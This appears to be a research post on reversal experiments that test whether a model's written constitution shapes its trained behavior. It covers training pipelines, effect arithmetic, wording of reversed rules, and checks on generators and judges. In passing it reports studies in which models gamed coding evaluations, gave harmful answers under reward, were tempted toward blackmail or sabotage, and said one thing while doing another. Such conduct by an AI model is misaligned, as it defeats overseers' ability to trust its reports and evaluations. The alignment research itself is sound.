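# Reversing a model's written principles to test whether they shape its behavior

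## What reversing the principles can show

Developers of language models write a document describing how they want a model to behave, called a constitution or model spec, and then train the model on it. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave and states that "its content directly shapes Claude's behavior". Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, distinguishes the two terms. A constitution in Anthropic's original sense was a list of principles used to make the training data, while OpenAI's Model Spec describes the behavior users should expect from the finished model. The two kinds of document have since become more similar, and "constitution" here means either.

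Anthropic's sentence is a causal claim, and comparing the finished model with the document is not enough on its own to test it. A model may tell the truth because it was trained on a constitution that requires it, because pretraining and earlier tuning had already made it truthful, or because almost any careful fine-tuning would have had that effect. A reversal experiment tries to distinguish these explanations. The experimenter rewrites the principles so that each calls for the opposite behavior or priority, trains a second copy of the same starting model on the rewritten text, and checks whether behavior moves the other way. The changes to the text can be quite small. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) reverses only the clause that ranks one value above another.

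### How the text gets into the model

Developers must convert a constitution's prose into examples and scores before they can train a model on it. They can do this in several ways, and the choice matters a good deal for a reversal because some ways keep more of the wording than others.

The method that gave constitutions their name works by critique and revision. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. When one prompt asked for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful or illegal in its answer, then rewrite the answer without it. In its revision, the model called the hack an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers repeated this cycle, drawing a principle at random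 each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions. The training data paired each original question with its revised answer and left out the critiques and principles.

The same work introduced AI preference labels, and Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, set the procedure out in five steps:

1. Write or generate questions that test for a trait, such as a stated desire for power.
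2. Have a model produce two answers to each question.
3. Show a feedback model the question, both answers and one principle, and record the probability it gives to each answer being the better one.
4. Train a preference model, which assigns a numerical score to any answer, on those probabilities.
5. Train the assistant by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score well.

Here the constitution reaches the model in training only as a pair of probabilities per question. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) criticizes Constitutional AI for using the specifications to produce labels without ever showing them to the model being trained.

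Another method puts the text in the prompt while a model writes answers, then removes it before training. The method predates constitutions. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) started with a long prompt C that made a model behave like a good assistant. They then fine-tuned the model so that its output without the prompt followed P(X|C), the distribution of its output with the prompt, and called this context distillation. Later versions mostly skip matching the distributions and train on the sampled answers directly. OpenAI does this with reasoning models, whose written reasoning cites the relevant policy, so some of the policy's wording reaches the trained model. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) also use rejected answers. A teacher model with the constitution in its prompt writes the preferred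 answer, the student model writes the rejected one without the constitution, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Synthetic document training carries over the most text. The generator writes articles, memos or stories about how the model behaves and why, and the model trains on them much as it trained on web pages. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) converted such documents into chats with the same information and found that the documents taught the facts of Claude's constitution better than the chats did.

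Lastly, a judge can supply the reward directly, without a preference model. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) had a Claude model check each answer against the constitution and used its verdict as the reward during reinforcement learning.

Pipelines often combine these. Khursheed and colleagues trained on synthetic documents, then on answers generated with the constitution in the prompt, and then with the judge's reward. Anthropic lists documents that teach the constitution, conversations where it might apply, responses in line with it and rankings of responses. If an experimenter reverses the principles in the documents but not for the judge, the two stages train the model in opposite directions, and a weak result gives little evidence about whether the text shapes behavior.

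### Why a good match is weak evidence

Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on a constitution with five rules. The starting model already partly followed the rules to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation. On a standard set of plainly stated harmful requests, it gave no harmful answers before or after training. Someone who tested only the trained model would find perfect agreement with the harm rule, even though the rule had no measurable effect on that test. The other two rules, a taste for certain cheeses and a preference for America, were included partly because the starting model had neither preference, which makes a change easy to see.

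Something similar happens with medical ethics. *MedConstBench* (2026) scored ten language models under four constitutions, swapping the texts rather than reversing them. Scores for beneficence, the duty to act for the patient's good, were high at baseline and barely changed under any constitution, while scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed more. If a model is already disposed to follow a principle, almost any sensible constitution will look effective.

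Character training can also change a model's behavior without the relevant sentence being the cause. In a later stage, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. Halfway through, the models with character training gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the model without it. Character training slowed the rise in harmful answers about as much in a model whose constitution lacked the harm rule (again a removal, not a reversal), so the effect came from some other part of the training, or perhaps from the training as a whole.

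Kundu and colleagues compared two almost ideally matched preference models. Both were trained on the same questions and the same pairs of answers, and they differed only in the principles used to label the answers. One set of principles targeted specific traits, such as a stated wish for power or self-preservation. The other was only about which answer was better for humanity. The two models did almost equally well on some of the traits, so a good score on those doesn't show that the targeted principles were necessary. The specific wording did make a difference on statements about wanting a self-identity, where the model trained with the general principles chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues leave open a related question, whether any stories that portray AI as kind and ethical could replace their stories of well-behaved AIs.

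Behavior can even match a principle that the text leaves out. Askell and colleagues used a prompt of 14 invented conversations, and the assistant didn't refuse a dangerous request in any of them. Models given this prompt still often avoided harmful behavior. The prompt made a difference, but it must have done so by leading the models to act like a kind of assistant they already associated with caution.

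### The arithmetic

Take one behavior that an experimenter can count, and measure its rate in three models. B0 is the rate in the starting model. B+ is the rate in the original arm, the run on the original principles. B- is the rate in the reversed arm, the same run on the reversed principles. Now suppose that training of this kind shifts the rate by an amount G whatever the text says, and that the content of the text adds a further shift C in the original arm and subtracts the same C in the reversed arm:

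B+ = B0 + G + C

B- = B0 + G − C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2C. Adding them leaves 2B0 + 2G. So:

**Content effect:** C = (B+ − B-) / 2

**General training effect:** G = (B+ + B-) / 2 − B0

An invented example shows why it is useful to measure both the content effect and the general training effect. Suppose a constitution tells a model to admit when it is unsure, and we measure the percentage of its answers to hard questions that express doubt. This is 40% for the starting model (B0 = 40), 70% after training on the constitution (B+ = 70), and 60% after training on a reversed constitution that tells the model to sound certain (B- = 60). The content effect is (70 − 60) / 2 = 5 points, and the general training effect is (70 + 60) / 2 − 40 = 25 points.

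Of the 30-point rise, 25 points come with either text and 5 depend on the constitution's content. Without the reversed arm, the developer would credit the constitution with all 30. The generator that writes the training answers may hedge by default, whichever constitution is in its prompt. The opposite mistake is to conclude that the text had no effect, when it had a small one, because the reversed arm ended up above the starting model instead of falling below 40. The raw gap between the arms is 10 points, twice the content effect, so comparisons between studies need to account for which of the two each study reports.

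All of this rests on two assumptions. One is that the effects add, which fails near the ends of the scale. Suppose the starting rate is 95 and training has no general effect. The original text raises the rate only to 99, because there is hardly any room above, and the reversed text lowers it to 55. The formulas then give a content effect of 22, which averages the sizes of a 4-point rise and a 40-point drop, and a general training effect of −18, when the true effect is zero. This problem will arise for behaviors that the starting model already shows nearly all the time, like the refusals of gpt-oss-20b on plain harmful requests.

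The other assumption is that the two texts are equally strong. In the example with 40, 70 and 60, the reversed text might have done nothing because the generator ignored it and kept writing the same hedged answers. The rise from 40 to 60 would then come entirely from general training, so G would be 20, and the original text would have added the other 10. This explanation fits the three numbers as well as the first one does. In general, when the texts differ in strength, the formula for the content effect gives the average size of their two effects, and half of the difference between those sizes is counted as general training. A neutral arm, trained on similar text that doesn't mention the behavior, would distinguish the two explanations, since its result should be 65 under the first and 60 under the second.

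Content effects are sometimes near zero. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on documents about aligned AI with one trained on documents about misaligned AI, and their alignment scores on chat and agent evaluations did not differ substantially.

### Three claims that a single result can blur

When the two arms behave differently, "the constitution shaped the model" could still mean that the text changed the training data, that the data changed the model's behavior, or that the model learned the principle and not only the examples made from it. Each of the last two claims can be false even when the one before it is true.

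The claim about training data needs a test, even though it sounds obvious, because it depends on details of the pipeline. Kutasov and colleagues built a dataset of conversations in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. When the researchers left this step out, the rate of misaligned behavior on their tests (fictional situations that tempt the model into blackmail or sabotage) was 19 times as high, at 19%. An earlier step had already encouraged answers in line with the constitution, but evidently that wasn't enough to get much of its content into the data.

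A plain reversal tests the first two claims together. If both are true, the reversed text leads the generator to write opposite answers, the model trains on them, and its behavior changes to match. If the arms then behave differently, both claims held. If they don't, at least one failed, and the experimenter has to read the data to find out which. Either result leaves the third claim open, because a model trained on thousands of overconfident answers will probably sound overconfident even if it has learned no rule about confidence. Under the preference-label route, the model never encounters the reversed sentence.

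Testing the model in situations far from its training examples helps to assess the third claim, but examples can generalize too. Kutasov and colleagues trained on roughly 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down a temptation much like those in the tests, and misaligned behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and keep to established norms, and deleted the instructions before training. In these transcripts the assistant still turned the temptation down but tended to reason about its values while doing so, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. So the model learned more than the refusal itself. But the reasons were part of the examples, so the model could have learned from richer examples without acquiring a principle as such.

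A better design keeps the demonstrations identical in both arms and changes only the text. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) did this in an invented world where the model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter, which ranks crews by qualification and by how little work they have had lately, and never mentions cost. The other described dispatchers who maximize profit. A control arm got unrelated text. All the models then trained on the same 8,192 demonstrations, in which the crew that ranked first under the charter was always the most profitable one, so the demonstrations couldn't favor either motive. On new cases where the charter and profit pointed to different crews, the model with charter documents chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the model with profit documents chose the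 profitable crew 92% of the time. The second model can have chosen the charter's crew in at most 8% of cases, so the gap between the arms is at least 82 percentage points, and half the gap is at least 41.

This is a swap, since maximizing profit is a different aim from the charter's, not its negation. It is still the closest thing to a test of the third claim, because the demonstrations cannot explain the difference. The documents might explain it without the model having learned a principle, because many of them contained worked cases of dispatchers applying the charter, which amount to demonstrations in prose. In a related run, two clauses of the charter appeared in the documents but not in the demonstrations. The largest model followed those clauses 53% of the time, against 19% for the control, and the gain shrank when the researchers replaced the worked cases with general descriptions.

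There is also the possibility that the documents shift behavior all by themselves and leave the lesson of the demonstrations untouched. Baines and colleagues propose a way to check. Write T for the rate of some trait and compute

T(documents and demonstrations) − T(demonstrations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

A positive value means that the documents have more effect when combined with the demonstrations than alone, as one would expect if the text changes what the model takes the demonstrations to be about. In their repeat of an earlier experiment on cheese preferences, which used six models and two texts, the value was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five.

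Asking a model about its principles doesn't settle whether they shape its behavior. Khursheed and colleagues gave models the same five rules with different justifications. When asked to explain a choice, one model cited its constitution and another cited American interests, each in line with its own text. But the justifications made little difference to the models' behavior once later training rewarded breaking the rules. Baines and colleagues found a sharper split between what a model said and what it did. After they replaced 2% of the shared demonstrations with ones that favored profit, the charter model chose the charter's crew 13% of the time, down from 90%, but it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

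## Writing the reversed principles

An experimenter can reverse a principle such as "Keep answers brief" in at least four ways. The simplest is to add "not" ("Do not keep answers brief"). Another is to state the opposite positively ("Give long, detailed answers"). If the text ranks brevity above completeness, the experimenter can swap the two. The experimenter can also keep the rule and change its reason, so that models in one arm learn to be brief because readers are busy and models in the other because long answers waste electricity. How to interpret a difference in behavior between the arms depends on which kind of reversal the experimenter used.

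### What each kind of reversal can test

Adding "not" to a principle changes the fewest words, so the original and reversed texts stay close in length and vocabulary. People also tend to reverse statements this way by default. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* cites an analysis of nearly 2,000 survey items in which 81% of the reversed items were negations. But a negation rules out one behavior without naming another. For example, "Do not recommend pencils" allows recommending pens, chalk or nothing. Negation can therefore test whether a text stops a behavior, but it is a poor test of whether a text produces the opposite behavior.

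Stating the opposite positively fixes this because it specifies what the generator should write and what the experimenter should count. The training method SAMI uses antitheses of its principles in a similar way. But the opposite can bring in something extra. "Give long, detailed answers" reverses the length but also adds a request for detail, which wasn't in the original. The opposite of "be formal" could be "be casual" or "be rude", and a model trained on "be rude" might change in ways that have little to do with formality.

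Swapping two priorities avoids most of that. "When an answer cannot be both brief and complete, choose brevity" becomes "choose completeness", and both values stay in the text. *Constitutional Value Potentials* reverses a clause this way. A swap tests whether the model learned the ranking, but the ranking only matters when the two values conflict. If few of the training questions force a choice between them, the arms train on nearly the same data. A real difference also won't show up if few of the test questions force that choice.

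Another test keeps a principle fixed and changes only the reason given for it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two explanations for the same set of cheese preferences, one that the cheeses were affordable and one that they were American. They trained one model on documents about each explanation, then trained both on identical conversations about cheese. The model trained on the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper options in areas like art and transportation, while the other took more pro-America positions on political questions. This shows that the reason can affect what a model does in new areas. It doesn't show whether the cheese rule itself works, because the rule was the same for both models.

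This kind of reversal fails when both reasons support the same answers to the test questions. Khursheed and colleagues wrote one constitution that justified the rule against harm by saying that the constitution assigns it, and another that said America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. Either reason supports refusing a harmful request. The small differences the researchers found suggest that neither reason protected the rule much better than the other, but the reasons could still matter on questions where they support different answers.

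### Why "do not be brief" is not "be long and detailed"

Logicians call opposites contradictory when they leave no middle ground, like "alive" and "dead". "Tall" and "short" are only contrary, because nobody is both but many people are neither. Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, use height to explain why reversed survey questions don't work as expected. A person of average height will agree with "I am not tall" and disagree with "I am short" without being inconsistent.

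"Brief" and "long" are also contraries, so an answer can be neither. A model that usually answers in six sentences may already comply with "Do not be brief", so training on that principle would change little. "Be long and detailed" would push the model to ten or twenty sentences. Using the negation would therefore break the assumption that the original and reversed texts are equally strong.

Elek and colleagues also hypothesize that people reading questionnaires tend to take "I am not big" to mean "I am small", but don't take "I am not small" to mean "I am big". If this asymmetry in negation carries over to answer length, "do not be long" is a stronger instruction than "do not be brief". Nobody seems to have tested this on constitutions.

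Wordings that look logically equivalent can get different answers. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of a sample of Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. The gap nearly disappeared when a 1989 survey asked about a speech by an admitted communist, which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow. *Not forbidding isn’t allowing* attributes the asymmetry to indifferent people, who endorse neither forbidding nor allowing, and supports this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults.

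Language models have a version of the same problem. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, asked 23 models whether they agreed with proposals about ethical dilemmas, some worded with "should" and some with "should not". Small open-source models agreed that the person should act 29% of the time. A consistent model would agree with "should not" the other 71% of the time, but these models did so only 20% of the time. Elkins and Chun think the models overlooked the "not", but a habit of disagreeing with whatever is proposed would produce much the same result. Commercial models were closer to consistent. American ones agreed with "should" 25% of the time and "should not" 60% of the time, and Chinese ones 31% and 73%. Agreeing with a statement is also different from complying with an instruction, as *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out about its own similar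 test.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions without using a particular word. When the model had less than a 20% chance of using the word without the instruction, it broke the instruction 5% of the time, compared with 44% when the chance was 80% or more. In 27% of the failures, the instruction had made the word more likely. The study covered one fairly small model and a narrow task, but a generator with a negated principle in its prompt is in a similar position. A negation is likely to be weakest against the model's strongest habits, which are also the hardest for any reversal to change.

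The most direct evidence on constitutions is mixed. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose between pairs of answers under each of 185 principles and checked how often its choice matched a human's. They labeled each principle as positive, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", or negative, such as "Choose the response that is least aggressive". The odds of a match were 1.27 times as high for positive principles, a difference of roughly six percentage points given the average match rate of 57.8%.

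After training, the pattern seemed to reverse. Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 58 of Anthropic's principles, and a judge compared its answers with the baseline model's under each principle. The judge preferred the fine-tuned model 63% of the time on a negative principle about aggression, and only 25% of the time on a positive one about putting humanity first. However, the positive and negative principles covered different topics instead of forming matched pairs, and many of the positive ones that did badly were also abstract. The lowest score, 23%, was for a negatively framed principle about ethical sensitivity. So I would not put much weight on a framing effect in either direction.

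Changing "Avoid slang" to "Use slang" reverses the principle's direction, but it also changes the framing from negative to positive. An experimenter cannot predict from these results which way the framing will bias the comparison.

One remedy is to write each principle four ways: "be brief", "do not be long", "be long" and "do not be brief". Averaging the results within each pair that asks for the same length cancels any fixed advantage of one framing, but it doubles the number of training runs. Giving both arms the same number of positive and negative principles avoids the extra runs. The effect of framing also depends on the training method. A judge choosing between two answers will pick the longer one whether the principle favors the "longer" or the "less brief" answer, but a generator writing from scratch can satisfy "do not be brief" with an answer of medium length.

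### Matching the two texts

Apart from direction, the two texts should be as alike as possible, because any other difference could explain a gap in behavior.

Li and colleagues show why length matters. They wrote three specs around the same five rules and used the same amount of training data for each. One spec had only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one split them into many subrules to match the length of the explained version. With only the rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions at a rate of 20%. The rate was 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Without the subrules version, Li and colleagues might have credited the explanations with the whole 18-point drop, even though the rate fell 8 points with a spec of the same length that had no explanations.

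The number of principles should match as well, since a text with fewer principles repeats each one more often in the same amount of training data. This can be hard. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compared a constitution of 40 principles with a control text about careful work, which is a neutral replacement and not a reversal. The researchers could find only 25 clearly distinct principles for careful work, so they wrote more scenarios for each one to make up part of the difference.

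Style and tone can differ between the arms even when the principles match, because generators tend to repeat certain phrases. In the constitutional data for *Constitutional adapters*, 33.6% of system prompts opened with the label "Deployment context:". The researchers cut this and similar stock phrases to under 1% of records. The control data had different repeated phrases, such as opening with "This assistant". A model could learn such phrases in one arm and not the other, and a judge might react to them.

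A reversed principle can easily end up less specific than the original. A generator and a judge can check an answer against "Answer in at most three sentences" but not against "be generous with words". The reversed principles also need reasons as thoughtful as the originals'. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples with good reasoning reduced misaligned behavior far more than examples that only showed the right action. If the original principles come with thoughtful reasons and the reversed ones are bare commands, the original arm may change more just because of that difference.

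### A worked pair

This invented set of four rules is harmless in both directions:

| Subject | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Answer in at most three sentences. Readers are busy, and a short answer gives them the point at once. | Answer in at least nine sentences. Readers are curious, and a long answer gives them the background as well. |
| Hedging | On matters of taste, use words such as "perhaps". Softer wording leaves readers room to disagree. | On matters of taste, use words such as "definitely". Firmer wording helps readers make a choice. |
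| Formality | Write formally, using full forms such as "cannot". A formal tone shows respect for readers. | Write casually, using short forms such as "can't". A casual tone puts readers at ease. |
| Product preference | When someone needs a writing tool, recommend a pencil over a pen. Pencil marks are easy to correct. | When someone needs a writing tool, recommend a pen over a pencil. Pen marks are hard to smudge. |

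Each rule has the same number of words as its reversal, and each set has 68 words in total. Every rule is a positive instruction. Writing the original formality rule as "do not use contractions" would have given one arm a prohibition where the other had an instruction. The reasons given for the rules are about equally good, and they all appeal to the reader's interests. If the reason for the reversed brevity rule were that readers deserve to have their time wasted, the rule would teach the model to be hostile as well as verbose.

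The hedging rule covers only matters of taste. A rule to say "definitely" about uncertain facts would train the model to mislead people, so the set of reversed principles would no longer be harmless.

The experimenter should next compare the rules with the starting model's behavior. An answer of six sentences follows neither brevity rule, so if the starting model averages six, following either rule requires a change of at least three sentences. If it already averages ten, the reversed rule requires no change, and the experimenter should raise its minimum. The product rule also has a middle ground, since a model can recommend both tools or neither, unless the test question requires a single choice.

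The rules can also interfere with one another. A nine-sentence answer has more places for a contraction or a "definitely" than a three-sentence answer, so the experimenter should count these per sentence rather than per answer. Counting contractions is also safer than asking a judge to rate formality, because the judge might score long answers as more formal just because they are long, which would hide some of the effect of the reversed formality rule.

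### Texts that contradict themselves

Suppose a single text says both "keep answers brief" and "give long, detailed answers". If the pipeline draws a principle at random for each training example, as the one built by Bai and colleagues did, about half the examples will favor short answers and half will favor long ones. A reversed text should produce consistently long answers, but this contradictory text is more likely to make the model brief on some questions and long on others, perhaps depending on small details of the prompt or on the random seed of the training run. The model's average answer length could be close to that of a neutral arm. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to measure how much the length varies, by asking the same question many times and repeating the training.

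Someone reversing a long constitution can easily introduce contradictions by accident, because the same principle often appears in more than one place. They may reverse "be honest" in one section but leave "never mislead the user" in another.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about contradictory principles, though the study did not reverse any principles or retrain any models. The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in use, sampled 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. One request asked for a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote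 a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposed to the value) to 6 (strongly in favor) and placed each model's answer on it. The researchers measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and taking the larger of the two, and they counted 1.5 or more as high.

Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of them. Zhang and colleagues then had three judge models check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec. A majority of the judges flagged all five answers as non-compliant or unclear in 0.7% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed little, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Many of these cases involved conflicting principles, such as assuming that users have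 good intentions and refusing to give information that might be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the models seemed to be "taking arbitrary positions within the trade-off".

This fits the prediction of inconsistent behavior, but only indirectly, because the study compared different models and did not measure whether one model contradicts itself. The models also differ in pretraining and other respects, and Zhang and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement to the spec alone. A conflict also doesn't always produce disagreement. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the spec also has a principle that no topic is off limits. Some other part of their training, or a prior disposition, presumably led them to refuse.

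Unclear principles affect judges too. The three judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of answers and o3 flagged 35.5%. If a judge supplies the reward in training, a contradictory text could have different effects depending on which judge the experimenter picks.

### Harmless rules or safety rules

Harmless rules make for a cleaner experiment. The starting model often has no strong preference about them, so its behavior can move in either direction, and a writer can give equally good reasons for both sides. Balancing the reasons is much harder for a rule like "do not help people cause serious harm". A generator with safety training may also soften the reversed version of such a rule or refuse to write it, which would leave the two arms of the experiment unequal in strength.

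The drawback is that a result about pencils may not tell us much about safety. The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. Yet on one set of coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the trained models cheated about as often as the starting model, despite the rule against gaming evaluations. An experimenter who tested only the cheese rule would have greatly overestimated how well the training worked.

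Reversing safety rules also has a drawback, because success produces a harmful model or harmful text. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this deliberately, using reversed harmlessness principles to generate toxic test data. For most questions about whether a constitution works, swapping the priority of two defensible values seems like a better compromise. For example, a constitution could rank a user's explicit instructions above the user's likely interests, or the other way around. The choice matters for safety, and a reasonable person could write either version. The cloud-cost request would be a good test question for that pair.

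## Checking that the reversal reaches the training signal

A reversal can fail before training starts if the generator ignores, softens or refuses the reversed text, or if the judge still ranks answers as it did before. Generating and scoring a few hundred answers takes much less compute than a training run, so the experimenter should check for these failures first.

### Comparing the data

One brevity rule in the worked pair allows at most three sentences, and the other requires at least nine. The experimenter puts each text in the generator's prompt, collects answers to the same questions, and adds a third batch written without either text. Someone then shuffles the answers, hides which batch each came from, and scores them. Brevity can be scored by counting sentences. Other traits may need a judge, which should see the question and the answer but not the text, because a judge told that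 an answer came from the "casual" batch may score it as more casual.

Suppose the answers average three sentences under the original rule, six with no rule, and seven and a half under the reversed rule. The original rule shortened the answers by three sentences, but the reversed rule lengthened them by only one and a half, so the reversed rule is weaker in practice, however closely the wording matches. The lengths of individual answers help show why. If nearly every answer in the reversed batch has seven or eight sentences, the generator applied a weaker version of the rule, and clearer wording or a few sample answers might help. If half the answers have nine sentences and half have six, the generator didn't follow the rule on some questions, and the experimenter should check which ones.

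Even two batches written under the same text will differ slightly, and that difference is the baseline for judging differences between batches written under different texts. Refusals need a separate count because they can change which questions each arm trains on. If the generator refuses a fifth of the questions in the reversed arm and the experimenter deletes only those answers, the two arms will train on different questions. Deleting the same questions from both arms avoids this.

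To check a judge, the experimenter keeps the answers fixed and changes only the text of the rule. For example, a judge might see 100 pairs, each with a short answer and a long one, and pick the long answer in 10 pairs under the original rule and 60 under the reversed rule. A judge that followed both rules perfectly would pick it in 0 and 100. As with trained models, the content effect in the labels is half the gap, or 25 percentage points.

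A small difference in the data can still lead to a large difference between the models, because reinforcement learning can amplify a slight but consistent preference. But if the data show no difference in the behavior being tested, it would be hard to attribute any difference between the trained models to the text.

### When instructions made little difference

Earlier language models often produced much the same output whatever their prompt asked for. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 prompt templates. Some described the task properly, some inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock, and some were misleading, for example asking whether the text was sports news. Models learned the task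 from examples just as quickly with the irrelevant templates as with the proper ones. Some misleading templates also worked about as well as proper ones, but every model did significantly worse with at least one of the two misleading kinds, mild and extreme.

Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, changed a prompt's examples instead of its instructions. They replaced the correct labels with random ones, and performance barely fell across 12 models. A model that recognizes the task from its format and then relies on what it already knows would produce both results.

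In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested reversed labels rather than random ones. They flipped every label in the prompt, so positive film reviews were labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They scored the models against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the reversal would score 0% and one that ignored it would keep its usual score. Small models mostly ignored the reversal. The GPT-3 models fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, but no lower. One of the larger models, text-davinci-002, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer more than three quarters of the time.

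When checking a generator, the result to watch for is the one seen in GPT-3, where the flipped examples disrupted the old behavior without producing the opposite. Someone who looked only for a change would have counted this as a successful reversal. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found the same thing in small models, which matched the flipped labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. The paper also stresses that no answer matched both the true label and the flipped one, but this adds no evidence because there were only two labels and all of them were flipped, so no answer could match both.

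Instruction tuning made this kind of reversal harder. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM, a Google model, scored as low as 31% against the original labels when all the labels in its prompt were flipped, while its instruction-tuned versions never scored below chance. Most generators and judges have been tuned this way. But *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that training models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored much of their ability to follow flipped labels, even though that training included no flipped labels.

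All but one of these studies used models from 2023 or earlier. Current models follow instructions far better, so the studies' failure rates are a poor guide to how often a generator in use today would fail. The studies' scoring method still applies because it distinguishes a text that the model ignored from one that merely confused it.

### Judges that must prefer the opposite

With a reversed text, a judge often has to choose the answer it would normally reject. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, measured how well judges can do this, although their main aim was to explain human preferences. They started with people's choices between pairs of answers and had a language model propose principles that might explain those choices. They merged similar principles, tested how often each one matched people's choices, and kept the best few as a constitution.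 A judge then used this constitution to choose between answers.

To get labels that oppose a judge's defaults, the researchers took pairs of answers from the AlpacaEval dataset, where four people had labeled each pair, and flipped the majority vote. The flipped labels therefore don't represent any real group's opinion. The researchers derived constitutions from 65 flipped pairs and tested them on 65 others. One principle favored answers with "incorrect or nonsensical logic". Adding a constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with the flipped labels from 27% to an average of 66% over six runs. In a further test with the constitution that had done best on the training pairs, agreement rose from 26% to 70%.

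A score of 70% is close to the most one could expect, though it may look like a partial reversal. GPT-4o with no constitution agreed with the original human labels only about 73% of the time, and inverting every one of its choices gave 72% agreement with the flipped labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo used the same constitutions, written by GPT-4o, but its agreement with the flipped labels rose only from 36% to 39%. An experimenter who chose it as the judge would have trained both arms on nearly the same preferences.

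A judge can also reverse preferences that the rewritten principles don't cover. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to a model's defaults may bring out an "opposite persona", which also chooses the opposite answer in comparisons that no principle covers. If that happened with the brevity rules, the reversed text might lead the judge to prefer false answers as well as long ones. The experimenter can test for this by including pairs of equal length in which one answer is false. The judge should make the same choices on those pairs under the original and reversed texts.

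Findeis and colleagues also swapped constitutions between two groups of people from PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people in many countries. Group A's labels came from 30 pairs in which people born in one region preferred an answer by the model Mistral-7B. Group B's came from 80 pairs in which people born in another region rejected an answer by Llama-2-7B. GPT-4o's choices matched group A's 77% of the time under group A's constitution, 58% with no constitution and 50% under group B's. Group A's principles tended to favor concise answers and group B's often favored more detailed ones, so the swap is close to a reversal on length.

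The 77% is probably too high, since the researchers tested each constitution on the same pairs they had derived it from. With 30 pairs, the difference between 77% and 50% is only about eight choices. Because Mistral-7B wrote all the preferred answers, group A's constitution may describe that model's style more than the group's taste. The judge matched group B's choices 61% of the time when using group B's constitution and 38% when using group A's, which is at least consistent with the group A result.

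The prompts from these experiments are worth copying because they told the judge to choose at random when no rule applied. A stricter version also told it not to follow its own opinion. Without such instructions, the judge uses its own defaults in cases the two texts don't cover, which makes the arms more alike. Random choices add noise but don't favor either side.

Some pipelines score answers with a reward model trained on a fixed set of human choices, and such a model usually can't take a written principle as input. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,002 rankings that order several answers by how well they follow a stated principle. They found that existing reward models adapted poorly to new principles, and trained one that takes the principle as input. If both arms of a reversal experiment share a conventional reward model, reversing the principles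 doesn't change that part of the training signal.

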